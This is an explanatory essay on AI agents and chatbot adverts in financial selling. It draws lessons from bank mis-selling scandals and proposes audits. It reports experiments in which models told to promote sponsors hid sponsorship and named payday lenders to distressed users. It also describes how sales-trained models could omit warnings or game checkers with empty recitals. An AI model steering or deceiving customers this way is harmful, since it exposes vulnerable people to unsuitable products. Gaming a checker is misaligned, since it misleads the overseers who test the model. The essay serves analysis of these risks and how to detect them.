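A customer who asks an AI agent about insurance is in much the same position as one at a bank counter. She knows less about the policy than the seller, relies on the seller's answers, and cannot see what the business behind them rewards. Mrs Plevin did not know how much of her premium was commission. Salvi and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of readers noticed any bias when a chatbot was openly pushing them towards sponsored books.

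The differences affect which remedies will work. An AI agent earns no commission and has no job to lose, so pay penalties can't improve its advice. In the flight experiments, raising the website's commission barely changed what the model recommended. A lower cap on commission, which Hayne wanted for life insurance, would do little to change such a model's advice directly, but it would give the business less reason to write a sales instruction.

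AI agents aren't paid, so firms that use them to sell also lose an excuse for mis-selling. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a firm tolerates some bad advice because the commission it pays staff to find customers also tempts them to sell to the wrong ones. A chatbot needs no bonus to answer everyone who turns up. If its advice still favours the most profitable product, the firm has either chosen that goal or failed to check for it.

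An AI agent's mistakes also reach more customers than a clerk's. A clerk who forgets to mention an exclusion might mislead a few hundred people a year. If an AI agent with a million customers leaves it out one time in 50, it misleads 20,000. But the firm can also find the fault and correct it for everyone at once. Even if the agent omitted the exclusion in only 1 per cent of conversations, a tester who held 300 trial conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the omission at least once. The same number of checks would have left most of the 1,900 branch advisers at Lloyds unexamined.

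### Adverts beside the answer

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised "answer independence", meaning that adverts do not influence the answers and are labelled and kept visually separate from them. By the end of August, the adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

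A separate model, called the orchestrator, reads the conversation, works out what the user might want to buy and writes search queries to find suitable adverts. The system then filters and scores the candidates, and an auction sets the price and selects the winner, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. OpenAI trained the orchestrator to consider value to the user before value to the advertiser, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. The orchestrator can also show no advert, which the company's engineers describe as "an ordinary, successful outcome", whereas few bank branches saw a conversation without a sale that way.

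Keeping adverts out of the answer addresses the best-documented danger. When Salvi and colleagues put sponsored books first but did not tell the chatbot to sell, its descriptions of sponsored and other books were almost the same on seven measures of language. Most of the steering in their experiment came from the instruction to persuade. OpenAI says its answers are not subject to such an instruction.

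The separation does not change who can afford to advertise. Suppose one insurer pays out little in claims, so it can spend £350 of each £500 premium on winning a customer, while a better insurer can spend only £100. If one click in 50 leads to a sale, the worse insurer can bid up to £7 a click and the better one only £2. Payment protection insurance, with its very high commissions, would have done well in such an auction. OpenAI's check for user value might screen out a poor policy, but only if the system can tell it is poor. An advert for it may look as relevant as any other.

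The adverts also reach people while they are making a decision, which is convenient for the advertiser. OpenAI tells advertisers that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives". Borrowers at the lender's desk had likewise just explained their finances when the clerk brought up insurance. A ChatGPT user is in a better position, because she can ask for other options before she clicks.

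### Which financial products can advertise

OpenAI has quickly loosened its limits on adverts in ChatGPT. It barred healthcare adverts when it announced the programme in January, according to AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT*, but by August it was accepting some health and finance adverts. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March.

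OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, let approved American firms advertise insurance, mortgages, car loans, personal loans, credit cards and investment services, case by case. They ban adverts for debt settlement and credit repair, and OpenAI may ask advertisers for proof of a licence. Automated systems do most of the reviewing, and people check some decisions.

The policy prohibits misleading adverts, but its examples are unfounded claims, exaggerated results and false endorsements, not omitted risks. It also has no equivalent of the suitability rule. It makes the advertiser responsible for protecting consumers, much as Mrs Plevin's broker, rather than her lender, had to check that the insurance suited her.

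One OpenAI rule does consider the customer's circumstances, by keeping adverts out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. This should prevent the situation Maier and colleagues tested, in which models told to promote payday lenders named them to users in distress. But the rule depends on what the user discloses, and someone who asks only which lender pays out fastest may need the protection most.

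Google is taking a different approach in AI Mode, the version of its search engine that writes an answer. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is extending adverts there to ten more countries and, in the United States, showing them after follow-up questions, and that it promises to label them clearly. Google also plans sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers and adverts that respond to users' questions, according to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*. If the model writes the pitch, users have to rely mostly on the label to tell that it is an advert, and labels did little to help the book buyers.

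Both companies have reasons to go further. Google told investors that AI Mode was earning less from adverts than the search it replaces, and OpenAI has said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday that this is a "dual-alignment problem", because a system that gives advice cannot easily keep the user's trust while also serving the advertiser.

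### Checking the promise from outside

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users can trust a chatbot's answers if the company trains it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it does not train its chatbot this way. Unlike most banks, it has made a promise specific enough to test.

OpenAI's launch terms allowed people on the free plan to turn adverts off in return for fewer daily messages. Researchers could therefore put the same thousand questions about loans and insurance to accounts with and without adverts, using the same model. They could then compare how often the answers favour advertisers and how often they mention drawbacks. A consistent gap would contradict the promise that adverts don't influence answers. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that the promise was kept, because a company that tilted its answers for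 everyone would also show no gap. Researchers would need to see the training goals and system prompts to rule that out.

Salvi and colleagues want independent audits of those things, and they want the law to separate recommendations from commercial goals. Advertisers can't help, because OpenAI shows them total views, clicks and sales but not the conversations that prompted their adverts.

### A transcript is not proof of understanding

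Hong Kong's banks had signed forms but no recordings of what staff had said. A firm that sells through an AI agent can keep a full transcript, which settles most disputes about what the customer was told, but not about whether she understood it. The firm could answer a complaint by pointing to one line in a long conversation, much as the banks pointed to a signature.

An AI agent can ask the customer to apply the risk to herself, which most clerks did not have time to do. If she has mentioned being self-employed, the agent can ask whether she thinks the policy would pay out if she ran out of work, and explain again if she gets it wrong. Royal Bank of Scotland's questionnaire for Series 35 had a somewhat similar effect on the only customer one salesman remembered pulling out.

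An AI agent that sells a product should not also judge whether the customer understood it. Hong Kong customers found that clerks had recorded the wrong age or attitude to loss on their forms, and a model that a firm rewards for completed sales could misrecord customers' answers too. A separate company could ask a sample of buyers a few days later what would happen if they lost their job or wanted to end the contract early. The firm would then have an estimate of how many of its customers understood the product, which no bank in these scandals seems to have had.

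### A duty against a reward

Australian advisers had to put clients first while working for groups that earned more when they did not. Developers can create the same situation by telling a model both to favour sponsors and to be fair. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to weigh the customer's and the company's interests equally, it still recommended the more expensive sponsored flight in 35 per cent of trials, only ten percentage points below the rate without that instruction. It still recommended the sponsored flight in some trials even when told to serve only the customer. This lesson carries over well, and so does Sah's remedy for human advisers, which is to remove the incentive.

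Some businesses will want to train an agent on sales anyway. They could also score it for stating risks accurately, and omissions would be easier to deter than they were with the invented clerk. Suppose the model earns one point per sale in training, and leaving out a warning raises the chance of a sale by 20 percentage points. Each omission then gains it 0.2 points on average. If a checker catches one omission in 50, as the clerk's manager did, the penalty has to exceed ten points to outweigh that gain. If a program checks every transcript and catches nine omissions in ten, a penalty of about a quarter of a point is enough.

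The checker has to be good, however. Maier and colleagues at first let their judging model read the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they reply. Because the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed, although the customer would never have seen that reasoning. The measured concealment rate was 3 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the original study.

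Training could also teach a model to recite warnings that satisfy the checker but mean little to the customer, like the Dutch slogan about borrowing money. Scoring whether a real or simulated customer understood the warning is harder to game than scoring whether the model gave it.

### "For information only"

British banks sold hedges under documents stating that they were not giving advice, and Hong Kong's banks said their staff only gave information. An AI company can easily add a similar disclaimer beneath every answer. Its customers are even less likely to notice the distinction between information and advice, because they may have told the chatbot about their debts, health and plans over many months, and its replies address all of them.

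The Financial Conduct Authority distinguishes advice from information, and a chatbot that tells a saver which fund to choose seems to be giving advice, as a bank employee would be. British selling rules also bind firms rather than individual clerks, so a bank that replaces its staff with an AI agent should still owe its customers the same duties. It is less clear who is responsible when an independent assistant discusses a loan and shows a lender's advert underneath.

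Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to children than to pensioners. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards in 2026 and introduced a bill to ban chatbot adverts aimed at minors. The ban would not cover adverts aimed at pensioners.

The Hong Kong legislature proposed presuming that a bank has given advice unless it can prove otherwise, and this rule would suit AI agents better. Under it, a firm could soundly design its agent either to give advice after asking about the customer's needs and finances, or to state only facts and refuse to choose for the customer. The firm could test which kind it had built by asking customers afterwards whether they thought the agent had recommended anything.

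The presumption can deprive people of useful guidance. Some British firms already withhold it for fear of giving regulated advice, and a chatbot that refused every question about money would leave people to guess or rely on less careful sources.

### Looking for harm before the complaints

Hong Kong's banks received hardly any complaints about Lehman products until Lehman collapsed. Customers whose insurance policy excludes them will not notice any sooner if an AI agent sold it, so their complaints will come just as late.

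Measures of satisfaction are no better. In March, OpenAI gave steady consumer trust and low advert dismissal rates as reasons to expand. Both are worth tracking, but many minibond buyers trusted their bank completely, and most of the Australians in ASIC's retirement study were pleased with advice that its assessors did not rate as good. OpenAI also uses user reports and other signals to find adverts that break its rules, but a truthful advert for an unsuitable loan breaks none of those rules.

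Firms can instead look for the harm directly, because they can replay conversations. Before launch, a firm could run a thousand scripted customers through the agent twice, once with the sales goal and once without, and count how often each version mentions the exclusions, the exit charge or the cheaper alternative. Any systematic difference is the effect of the goal. If the developer trained the agent on sales, the firm has to compare it with the model from before that training, and the developer may be the only one who has that version.

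The scripts should include awkward customers, such as the self-employed builder with a bad back and someone who would be better off buying nothing. Reviewers also have to look at which questions the agent asks, since Li's judging model did not flag slanted conversations until it took into account what the shopper had not been asked about.

One clean test of an AI agent is not enough, because its behaviour can change. Maier and colleagues found a rate of 45 per cent for GPT-4o, while the earlier study's figures imply about 71 per cent, and they think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model in between. An agent that remembers past conversations may also treat a regular customer differently from a tester's new account. Firms would need to repeat the tests after every update and keep old versions for as long as customers can complain, which for a ten-year loan would be many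 years.

### Might an AI agent be more honest than a clerk?

There is a good case that an AI agent without a sales goal might explain risks better than a bank clerk. The hypothetical clerk was more than ten times as tempted on the last afternoon of the month as on the first day, but the agent has no monthly target to meet. It can explain an exclusion as fully the thousandth time as the first, in the customer's own language and whenever she wants. She may also find it easier to refuse, since no familiar clerk will lose money or take offence, though nobody has tested this with financial products.

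Without a selling instruction, the chatbots in the book experiment did not promote sponsored titles. Newer models sometimes leave out a sponsor whose product the user doesn't need. When users asked for help with maths problems that the models could solve, GPT-3.5 Turbo promoted a sponsor's study tool in 58 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in only 4. But both models named a payday lender or its loans to the distressed user every time, so the improvement did not extend to the product most likely to do harm.

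Honesty can also attract customers. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked adverts in chatbots. Claude's downloads rose from about 63,000 a day in January to a peak of roughly 225,000 a day a month later, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. This is thin evidence that people choose an assistant for its independence, because a Super Bowl commercial would raise downloads whatever its message.

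None of the experiments compares an AI agent with a clerk on commission selling the same product to similar customers. The optimistic case therefore depends on what firms ask their agents to do, and a firm that paid large bonuses for selling payment protection insurance could just as easily have written a sales goal into a system prompt.

### An agent on the customer's side

Few bank customers could afford their own adviser, and the small firms that bought hedges had almost nowhere to find one. An AI agent working for the customer could read the whole prospectus, calculate the break cost if interest rates fell and ask the seller's agent about exclusions. Maier and colleagues showed how much a single request can do by asking for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable flight. They expect comparison services to develop around AI assistants, as they did around airfares, and to limit how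 much extra a sponsor can charge. Comparison should work better for flights than for insurance policies, which differ in more than price.

Sellers' websites may block agents that shop for customers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers in July 2025 unless a website allows them. Crawlers mostly collect pages in bulk, while a customer's agent might only compare three loans. A website may not be able to tell them apart. The paper proposes that an agent should identify itself and have the same access as the person it represents, with limits on how fast it can make requests.

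Someone also has to pay for the customer's agent. If advertisers do, the customer again has an adviser whose income comes from sellers. OpenAI's more expensive plans have no adverts, so people with less money are more likely to see adverts, and a bad loan also harms them most.

Banning the adverts could hurt the same people. Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company that chooses the quality, price and number of adverts for each of its plans. In the model, adverts allow some people to get a useful service who would otherwise have none. Subscribers on partly ad-supported plans are worse off because the company makes those plans worse, and ad-free subscribers are worse off because the company can then charge them more. In some settings, a moderate limit on adverts is better for consumers overall than either a ban or no limit.

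The British ban on commission raised a similar problem for people with small savings. But the model assumes a single company with no competitors. It also treats a slanted recommendation as only a less useful answer, which probably understates the harm when the recommendation is for a ten-year loan.
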